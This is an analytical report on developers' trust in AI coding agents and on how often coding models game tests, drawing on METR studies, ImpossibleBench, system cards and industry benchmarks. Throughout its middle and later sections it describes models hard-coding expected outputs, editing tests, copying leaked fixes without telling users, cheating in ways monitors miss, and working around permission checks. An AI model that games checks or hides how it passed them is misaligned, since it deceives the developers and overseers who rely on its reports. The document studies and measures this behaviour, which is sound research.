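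Self-reports have meanwhile become far more optimistic. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building a polished chart for a minor result. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

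The survey's sample is self-selected, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The same gap appears at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October 2026. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

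The 19% slowdown describes experienced developers working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, so it is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The finding that people misjudge their own gains could well hold for newer tools, but the evidence for it is limited. In its 2026 survey report, METR said it knew of only one study that had compared what developers believed with what a field experiment measured for the same people, which was its own trial of 16 developers.

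### Changes that pass the tests and still need work

It is easier to check whether AI code is correct than how long a job would have taken without AI. Developers usually propose changes to a shared project as pull requests, which another developer reviews before merging them into the main code. METR has twice compared the results of automated tests with reviewers' judgments.

In the first audit, METR (2025) gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed some of the changes by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. METR attributed this to missing tests and problems with formatting and general code quality. One of its researchers warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously because the sample was small.

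The second audit was larger and used outside judges. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects that supply problems for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source projects and scores an AI system's solutions by running tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good code.

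Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's score by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The tests rarely rejected valid changes, as maintainers found one among the failures for only one of 27 problems.

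Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also produced more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

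METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many refused changes were "almost right". Before adjustment, the models' average score was 34.9 points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. The gap shrank to 23.8 points when METR counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. If all the accepted changes also met that standard, about a third of the refused changes (11 of every 35) were nearly finished, and the rest needed substantial work despite passing every test.

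Ordinary error probably accounts for most of these failures. An agent on this benchmark normally doesn't see the tests that decide its score, so it has little chance to write code just to satisfy them. The tests leave some requirements unchecked. Changes refused over code quality may contain no error at all, although a developer who had to rewrite one might well tick "almost right, but not quite".

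Although METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI, each model had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human developer would. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better even without better instructions. Still, it was reasonable for developers answering the 2025 surveys to doubt changes from the models they were then using, even when those changes had passed their tests.

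### Reviews and reverts in company records

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

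The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth had causes other than AI. The researchers estimated the gain associated with AI at about 1.5 times by comparing developers with colleagues in the same month. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

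The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, and the company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests (%) | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39 | about 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19 | about 84 |
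| Merged | 91 | 85 |

About half of all pull requests had a human reviewer who approved without writing anything, and that share hardly changed. These reviewers may have read the code carefully or only glanced at it. The share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is good evidence that the company wasn't shipping a lot of obviously broken code, since somebody would have had to undo it. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it.

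Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them are faulty, and staff find and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2%. A year later it merges 2,000 changes a month, 120 are faulty, and fewer people read the code, so staff find and revert a third. That makes 40 reverts, and the rate is still 2%, although the number of faulty changes left in place has risen from 20 to 80.

He and colleagues can't rule out something like this. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, which is reassuring. But this check would miss fixes by other people and faults that took longer to surface.

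Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms, so their results depend less on one company's habits. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the increase in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero. In their model, the cause is a bottleneck in code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 days before adoption to 10.48 after, and that comments per request rose 35%. One of the article's summary points wrongly applies the 49% to comments. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the share of pull requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled.

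That doubling is a better sign of "almost right" code than any revert rate, because it counts faults that people found before release. But larger changes or more cautious reviewers could also explain it. At the one company they studied, He et al. found that AI-written pull requests went through no more rounds of revision than others of similar size, though they took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

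*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that open-source projects merge agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although pull requests from four of the five agents draw more comments than human ones do. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI close without any explicit review. Quick approval could mean that maintainers trust the code, that the changes are small, or that nobody has time to review it.

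### What a trust percentage can stand for

Developers can base their trust in AI only on the mistakes they notice, and how many they notice depends on how closely they look. Suppose two developers each accept 100 changes from the same agent, and 20 of each developer's changes are faulty. One reads every change and finds 18 of the faults. The other reads half of the changes, checks only that the tests pass for the rest, and finds nine. Because she has seen half as many mistakes, she has more reason to tell a survey that she trusts the tool, although 11 faults remain in her code and two in her colleague's.

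Reported trust can therefore rise because developers check less, or fall because they check more, even if the tool stays the same. Checking is often incomplete. Fewer than half of Sonar's respondents always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, and at the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026. If developers elsewhere also check less as they produce more, surveys could show trust recovering without any improvement in the code.

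Surveys record developers' confidence but not the faults they miss, so they can't show whether trust is calibrated. Company records show what people approved, but not how sure they were or how many faults they missed. Becker and colleagues compared belief with measurement, but only for speed, and the average belief was wrong by 39 percentage points. Developers may judge correctness better than speed, because they eventually see wrong results but never learn how long a job would have taken without AI.

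Stack Overflow's 2025 trust figure of 33% therefore reflects how carefully respondents read AI code as well as how reliable the code was. It can't be converted into an error rate, and a fall of ten points doesn't mean the code got worse. Deliberate exploitation of tests would be especially hard to detect from such a figure, because the developers who rely most on passing tests are the least likely to discover it.

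## How often coding models game tests

Researchers measure how often models game tests by giving the models coding tasks and checking how they passed. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, and in one case changing only the instructions moved a single model across almost that whole range. Several widely used coding models have clearly gamed tests since early 2025, but none of these figures measures how often this happens in ordinary programming work.

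### Test gaming during training

In March 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its reasoning models had gamed tests during training. The evidence was in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also found that penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it can backfire. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in cleverer ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. A falling rate of detected gaming can therefore mean either less gaming or better hidden gaming, and this uncertainty applies to most of the reductions that model developers have claimed since.

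In the system card (safety report) released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic wrote that the model occasionally special-cased tests. Usually it returned the expected values directly, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its code. It mostly did so after several honest attempts had failed, for example because the tests had conflicting requirements. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

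Anthropic's user testing had missed the special-casing. The company said this was because the behaviour was infrequent in normal use and arose mainly in long agentic sessions, whereas automated classifiers detected it in the training transcripts. Anthropic said its changes to training then "significantly reduced" special-casing in typical use, but gave no rate for before or after.

The same card reports that Anthropic ran classifiers over the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking. With no cases in a sample that size, the true rate on such prompts is very probably below 0.03%. This is a poor guide to the rate in everyday coding, because the prompts were general, some written by people and some by machine, and a behaviour that appears after repeated failures in a coding session would rarely show up among them.

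In its next system card, published in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to hard-code answers. Taucher (2025) quoted the passage on a forum for users of the Lean programming language. The card also gave rates for a set of impossible tasks, but some were wrong. Anthropic published the correct numbers with Claude Opus 4.1 in August and corrected the card in September (Anthropic, 2025). Rates copied from the card before then may be wrong.

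Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that some training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login details. The model then guessed login details in other tasks, and Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from future training. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. That rate doesn't include failed attempts to cheat.

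### How the task changes the rate

METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, which sets problems in AI research engineering, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the difference arose because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

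These figures are probably too low. METR looked for gaming in two ways, by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model flag suspect transcripts for people to review. When METR tried both on one set of runs by an older Anthropic model, the high scores led to three gamed runs and the AI monitor to four, but only two runs appeared on both lists. If the two methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the true total is

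3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6

which is one more than the five they found between them. That is far too few runs for a firm estimate, but each method clearly missed some.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem of detection by altering existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that counts the vowels in a word, while a test expects "banana" to have four. A correct function returns three and fails, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. The researchers told the models to prioritize the instructions and not change the tests, so the ideal score is 0%.

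The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. Each task comes in two versions. One changes the expected answer in one test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed three of the 103 puzzles with one changed answer, or 2.9%. None of these tasks had an honest solution, so when one answer was changed, GPT-5 gamed the tests about 26 times as often on SWE-bench as on the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 passed 49%.

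Claude models edited the tests in at least 79% of their gamed passes on contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as code that recognised the test or gave a different answer each time the test called it. Edited tests are easier for a reviewer to notice, because the changed file appears in the list of files to approve, while a trick inside the program looks like part of the solution.

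Studies seem to disagree on whether models game tests more on easy or hard problems. Zhong and colleagues found that models gamed the altered versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment that gave them no way to find the answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, for example in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer, and did so mostly on the hardest problems.

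Both findings can be true. In *ImpossibleBench* an honest attempt always fails, so an easy task may leave the model more time to find a trick. When an honest solution exists, a model can solve the easy problems properly and has a reason to look for shortcuts only when it gets stuck. Everyday programming is closer to Gui's setting, since most tests developers write can be passed honestly. If this explanation is right, models should game tests most on the jobs that are hardest for them, which are often the ones where a developer would most like help.

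### Instructions and access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the puzzles with contradictory tests. All four forbade changing the tests. The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the strictest were to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tasks with the loosest instructions and 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.

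Wording made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the models end a task by asking for a person to step in had a larger effect than wording on OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the normal versions of the tasks.

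The main results come from the strictest prompt wording, which few developers would type. A developer with a broken program is more likely to write "get the tests passing". If one of the tests is faulty, that request may be more likely to produce a gamed result than the headline figures imply.

Clear instructions don't always stop a model from gaming its score. METR tested four different warnings in the instructions for a task on which o3 often did this, running each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. In the version that presented the work as helping scientists, o3 still planned to game the score in 14 of 20 runs. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans for gaming a task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

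Anthropic's tests of impossible coding problems suggest that its models got better at following the instructions for such problems during 2026. Figures for two of Anthropic's system cards appear in All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* and in *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card.

| Model | Gamed, with no warning (%) | Gamed, when told not to (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 37.5 |
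| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 12.5 |

Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the problems exactly as often as Claude Opus 4.6. It improved only when given the warning, so only users who give the warning benefit. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts for each. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be luck, while the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% is ten attempts and probably is not.

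### Copying a known fix

Coding benchmarks often use old bugs from public projects, so the correct fix is usually online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the maker of the Cursor code editor checked whether models were looking up these fixes. The company built an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

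Cursor then ran the benchmark again with the project's history removed and most internet access blocked. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor sells access to coding models and has little to gain from reporting that its own model dropped the most, so that result is fairly credible.

The 63% makes the problem sound bigger than the drop in the score does. Solutions with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original 87.1:

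0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9

The model's score fell 14.1 points when Cursor removed access to the fixes, so the model could apparently have solved, unaided, about three-quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had copied. This estimate is rough because the stricter set-up also blocks ordinary reading of documentation, and because scores vary between runs of the same benchmark.

Copying a known fix is reward hacking on a benchmark because the score is supposed to measure whether the model can solve the problem. In ordinary work, an agent that finds and applies the official fix for a bug saves its user time, and the code is probably correct. The developer has reason to complain only if the agent hides where the code came from or copies something that doesn't suit her project. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 used leaked answers in a coding test without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier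 models, and at a much lower rate than Claude Opus 5.

Cursor's other comparison, on SWE-bench Multilingual, shows newer Claude Opus models looking up answers more often. Blocking access lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.3 points at its highest setting, but it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 9.1. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7, looking up answers seems to have become more common, while gaming after a warning became much rarer, so whether gaming was rising or falling in early 2026 depends on which behavior is meant.

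### One model, three scores

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

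| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating runs can change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the cheating runs are excluded. Only the 60% figure puts the horizon above 16 hours. There are few longer tasks that could settle the question at GPT-5.6 Sol's level, and excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative tasks.

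METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, which makes 270 hours implausible. METR also reported that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested with the same software, but gave no percentage. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

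METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids, whether or not a test is involved. Some of what METR counted would never arise in a developer's own project, which has no hidden scoring program to exploit. A model that looks for such a program on METR's tasks might also take shortcuts with ordinary tests, but METR's results don't measure that.

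### Why the rates don't line up

Two benchmarks from late 2026 cover many of the same companies. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built CheatBench to track shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the CheatBench results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December, which includes a test of reward hacking. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the tracker's figures.

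| Developer | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Meta | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) | – |
| DeepSeek | 75% | – |
| Google | 75% (Gemini) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 78% (Grok) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Claude Opus 5.5 is in both columns, and its rate on CheatBench is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Both rates are valid because the tasks differ. The benchmarks agree much more on the models' rankings than on their rates, and in both, Anthropic's model has a far lower rate than Google's and xAI's. The rankings may also depend on the prompts. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

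Gray Swan's test has only 25 scenarios, so a model that behaves well on it may still behave badly in other situations. A rate of 0.8% is less than one scenario in 25, so the company must have run each scenario several times or given partial scores. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, Gray Swan says it pays for its published evaluations itself and controls the findings.

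Even for the same model on identical tasks, rates would differ because researchers count different things. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes 60. It tries to game 30 of the 100 and succeeds in 12. METR, which also counted failed attempts by o3, would report 30%. Zhong and colleagues count only the attempts that succeed, so they would report 12%. Cursor's headline figure is the share of passed tasks that were gamed, which here would be 12 of 60, or 20%.

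### From test tasks to everyday work

Laboratory rates are conditional. *ImpossibleBench* measures how often a model games the tests when it has no honest way to pass them. To get from there to everyday work, one also needs to know how often a developer's agent has tests to run, and how often it can't pass them honestly:

share of jobs gamed = share with tests × share of those where honest work fails × gaming rate when it fails

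A model could game the tests on most impossible tasks and still rarely do so on real ones. If half of an agent's jobs come with tests, honest work fails on a tenth of those, and the agent games the tests in half of those cases, it games 2.5% of its jobs. None of these inputs comes from a measurement. The rate could be 10% with faulty tests and difficult old code, and it is zero for a web designer who never writes tests.

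There are few counts of test gaming in real sessions, and the nearest one measures a different behavior. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job. If a job took 200 completions and the cases were spread evenly, 0.01% of completions would mean about 2% of jobs were affected.

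Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased tests infrequently in normal use. This is the most direct statement any AI developer has made about everyday frequency, but it includes no figure. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer whose assistant deleted a file of tests, and Gene Kim describes a similar incident in his foreword to DORA's report. These accounts show that gaming happens outside laboratories, but not how often, because people don't post about sessions in which their tests were left intact.

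The gaming METR saw in 2025 was rather easy to spot. The models usually described what they were doing, and the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways. METR thought a glance at the code would generally be enough to notice. Detection was less reliable in *ImpossibleBench*, where AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gamed puzzles but only 42% to 65% of the gamed SWE-bench tasks, in which a change may involve several files. In one case the model justified its trick as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted the excuse, as a tired human reviewer might have.

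### Reported gaming by release date

Each rate below comes from a different test, so the rows do not form a trend. Where a model's release month is uncertain, the table gives the date of the report of its test results.

| Released | Model | Reported gaming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Special-cased tests, "infrequently" in normal use | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | o3 | 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs (early version); 49% of SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests | METR; Zhong and colleagues |
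| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Rates on impossible tasks, corrected in September 2025 | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% of SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests | Zhong and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 76% of SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of puzzles with one changed answer | Zhong and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% of impossible problems; 37.5% when told not to | All Things How |
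| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% of impossible problems; 12.5% when told not to | All Things How |
| 2026, restricted access | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% of impossible problems; 20% when told not to | *Reward Hacking* |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Known fix retrieved in 63% of SWE-bench Pro successes | Jain |
| June 2026 (report) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software | METR |
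| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Used leaked answers without telling the user much more often than Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Successful cheating in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% on Gray Swan's test | Fakti |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% on CheatBench; 4.1% on Gray Swan's test | IT Brew; Fakti |
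| December 2026 (report) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% on Gray Swan's test | Fakti |
| December 2026 (report) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% on Gray Swan's test | Fakti |
| December 2026 (report) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% on Gray Swan's test | Fakti |

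## Whether reward hacking explains the decline, and what the surveys cannot tell apart

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, o3 in April, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. On 29 May, Stack Overflow opened the survey that recorded its first large fall in trust. Reward hacking is an obvious possible explanation, because models with a documented tendency to game tests reached developers shortly before developers reported trusting AI less.

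### The case for a link

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures reward hacking on programming problems, adds to the evidence from the dates. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a clear outlier in how readily it gamed problems with unambiguous instructions. The model was also one of the newest available to developers that spring.

Gaming could also damage trust more than its frequency suggests. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a program that calculates holiday pay, and the agent introduces an ordinary bug. A test fails, she asks the agent to fix it, and her opinion hardly changes, because she expected some bugs and has tests to catch them. If she later discovers that the agent made the test pass by changing the expected amount, she can't rely on any test it has edited. She may have to recheck a month of work, and after that she might well choose "highly distrust" on a survey.

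Nobody seems to have argued in print that reward hacking explains the decline, or to have tried to refute the idea. Erin Yepis, who runs the Stack Overflow survey, and Jody Bailey, the company's product and technology chief, talked about the decline on the podcast *Software Engineering Daily* in October 2025. They and the host, Sean Falconer, discussed high expectations, compulsory use and the time it takes to learn the tools as explanations, and none of the three mentioned test gaming. Their silence is weak evidence against a link, because they were interpreting answers to a questionnaire that had no option for it.

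### Heavy users and agent users

If gaming drove the decline, trust should have fallen most among people who use AI all day, and above all among those who hand whole tasks to agents. The 2025 answers seem to point the other way. Daily users trusted AI more than weekly users did, by 49% to 30%. Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, an article for the news site TechRepublic, reports the same pattern for favourability, with 88% of daily users and 64% of weekly users favourable. Those two groups supply

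0.471 × 88 + 0.177 × 64 = 52.8

of the 59.7 points of overall favourability. The other 35% of respondents used AI monthly, rarely or never, and only about one in five of them was favourable. They make up roughly 70% of all the respondents who were not favourable towards AI, and they had the least chance of finding a gamed test in their own work.

However, the hypothesis predicts a change in trust, and these figures show only its level. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow first split the "yes" answer on AI use by frequency in 2025, so there is no 2024 figure for daily users with which to calculate whether their trust fell.

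Selection could also hide a fall in trust, because developers who lose trust may stop using AI every day. Suppose 100 people use AI daily and 55 of them trust it. Ten of the 55 find that the AI gamed tests, lose their trust and cut back to weekly use. Of the 90 remaining daily users, 45 trust AI, so trust in this group drops only from 55% to 50%. If ten people who never trusted AI also cut back, 45 of the remaining 80 trust it, and the figure rises to 56%.

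Yepis similarly told Shein that developers who don't use AI may be reacting to poor early experiences. Those experiences could have included gamed tests. But many of those who had given up on AI by mid-2025 would have tried it in 2023 or 2024, when they mostly had chatbots and autocompletion, which rarely have a test to game.

### How many developers could have noticed by mid-2025

Only 30.9% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used agents at work, too few to easily explain a ten-point fall in trust. But the fall among people who used AI was probably nearer four points. Agent users were 39% of that group (30.9 ÷ 78.5), so if they alone caused the fall, about one in ten of them would have had to stop trusting AI.

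Whether one in ten had reason to depends on how often agents gamed tests in ordinary work, which nobody has measured. Take an agent user who gave an agent 100 jobs in the spring of 2025. If the agent gamed 2.5% of them and she noticed half of those cases, the chance that she found at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)¹⁰⁰ = 72%

If the gaming rate were a tenth as high, about 12% of agent users would still have had a reason to lose trust, though some of them would have ignored it. So the low use of agents in 2025 does not rule out a small effect on trust.

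In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 42.8% of those who answered the question on models had worked with Claude Sonnet, the family that includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was also the most admired model family, meaning that the largest share of its users wanted to keep using it (67.5%, compared with 61.2% for OpenAI's GPT models). If special-casing had put many developers off, Claude Sonnet should not have ranked first in admiration.

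OpenAI's reasoning models, the family that includes o3, also scored higher than the GPT models, at 63.6%. The comparison is rough because each family covers several versions, some from 2024. Developers can also want to keep a tool they don't trust if the alternatives are worse.

### DORA's respondents

If reward hacking had caused a widespread loss of trust, the loss should appear in every survey that asks about trust, but DORA's figure improved in 2025. DORA's question was also well timed to detect such a loss. The survey ran from 13 June to 21 July and asked how much people had trusted AI output "in the last 3 months", so respondents were rating AI over a period that began in March or April, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Stack Overflow's question has no time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot from 2023.

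The improvement in DORA's figure rules out a collapse in trust across the profession, but it could have masked a small decline caused by reward hacking. About 39% of DORA's respondents had used agent mode. If one in ten of those users lost trust because of reward hacking, the figure would have worsened by about four points, and the survey's new wording and the spread of AI could together have outweighed that.

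### Whether trust recovered in 2026

If gaming lowers trust, trust should recover when models game tests less. Both halves of that prediction are hard to check. *EvilGenie* covers 145 unambiguous programming problems and nine ambiguous ones, and finds no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all models, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. But models that solve more problems also game fewer, and the paper does not rule out that gaming has moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

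Stack Overflow's overall trust rating has no comparable figure for 2026. The nearest substitute is a survey of about 1,100 people in late April 2026, which the company describes in *Agents on a leash*. Use of agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% the year before, while the share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy had fallen from 57% to 47%.

Part of that drop probably comes from the change in who was using agents. If agent users and everyone else had each kept their 2025 opinions and only the sizes of the groups had changed, the drop from 57% to 47% would require 32% of agent users and 68% of the others to be strongly concerned. That 36-point gap seems too wide, since the company reports that concerns diminish only "a bit" among daily users, so some people probably did become less worried.

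The 47% is also hard to reconcile with the post's breakdown by job. In the five job groups on its chart, between 28% and 41% of respondents definitely agreed that accuracy was a concern. The lowest figure was for full-stack developers, the most common job in the sample. Either the remaining respondents definitely agreed far more often, or the two sets of figures are percentages of different groups of respondents.

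Developers used agents much more in the same year. @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026) reports from JetBrains' survey that the share of professional developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 18% in January to 39% by the summer. ITHome's summary of the JetBrains results, *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), reports that more than half of employed developers who use agents had done over 60% of the past month's development tasks with their help.

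Concern about accuracy fell as agents took over this much work, though it should have grown if test gaming were turning agent users against AI. Models may have been gaming tests less, or developers may have been missing more of the gaming, and a survey of opinions can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much gaming a survey can detect

Let *e* be the share of an agent's jobs that fail through ordinary error, *g* the share that it games, and *d* the share of gamed jobs in which the developer notices. Assume for now that she notices every ordinary error. The share of jobs that she knows went wrong is then

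known failures = *e* + *g* × *d*

Her trust can respond only to this total, and very different agents can produce the same one.

| | Ordinary error (*e*) | Gamed (*g*) | Gamed jobs noticed (*d*) | Known failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little gaming, half of it noticed | 10% | 2% | 1/2 | 11% | 12% |
| Three times the gaming, less of it noticed | 10% | 6% | 1/6 | 11% | 16% |
| Some honest failures become gamed ones | 8% | 4% | 1/4 | 9% | 12% |

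Gaming triples between the top two rows, and the number of failed jobs rises by a third. The developer still knows of 11 failures in every 100 jobs, so she has no reason to change her survey answer.

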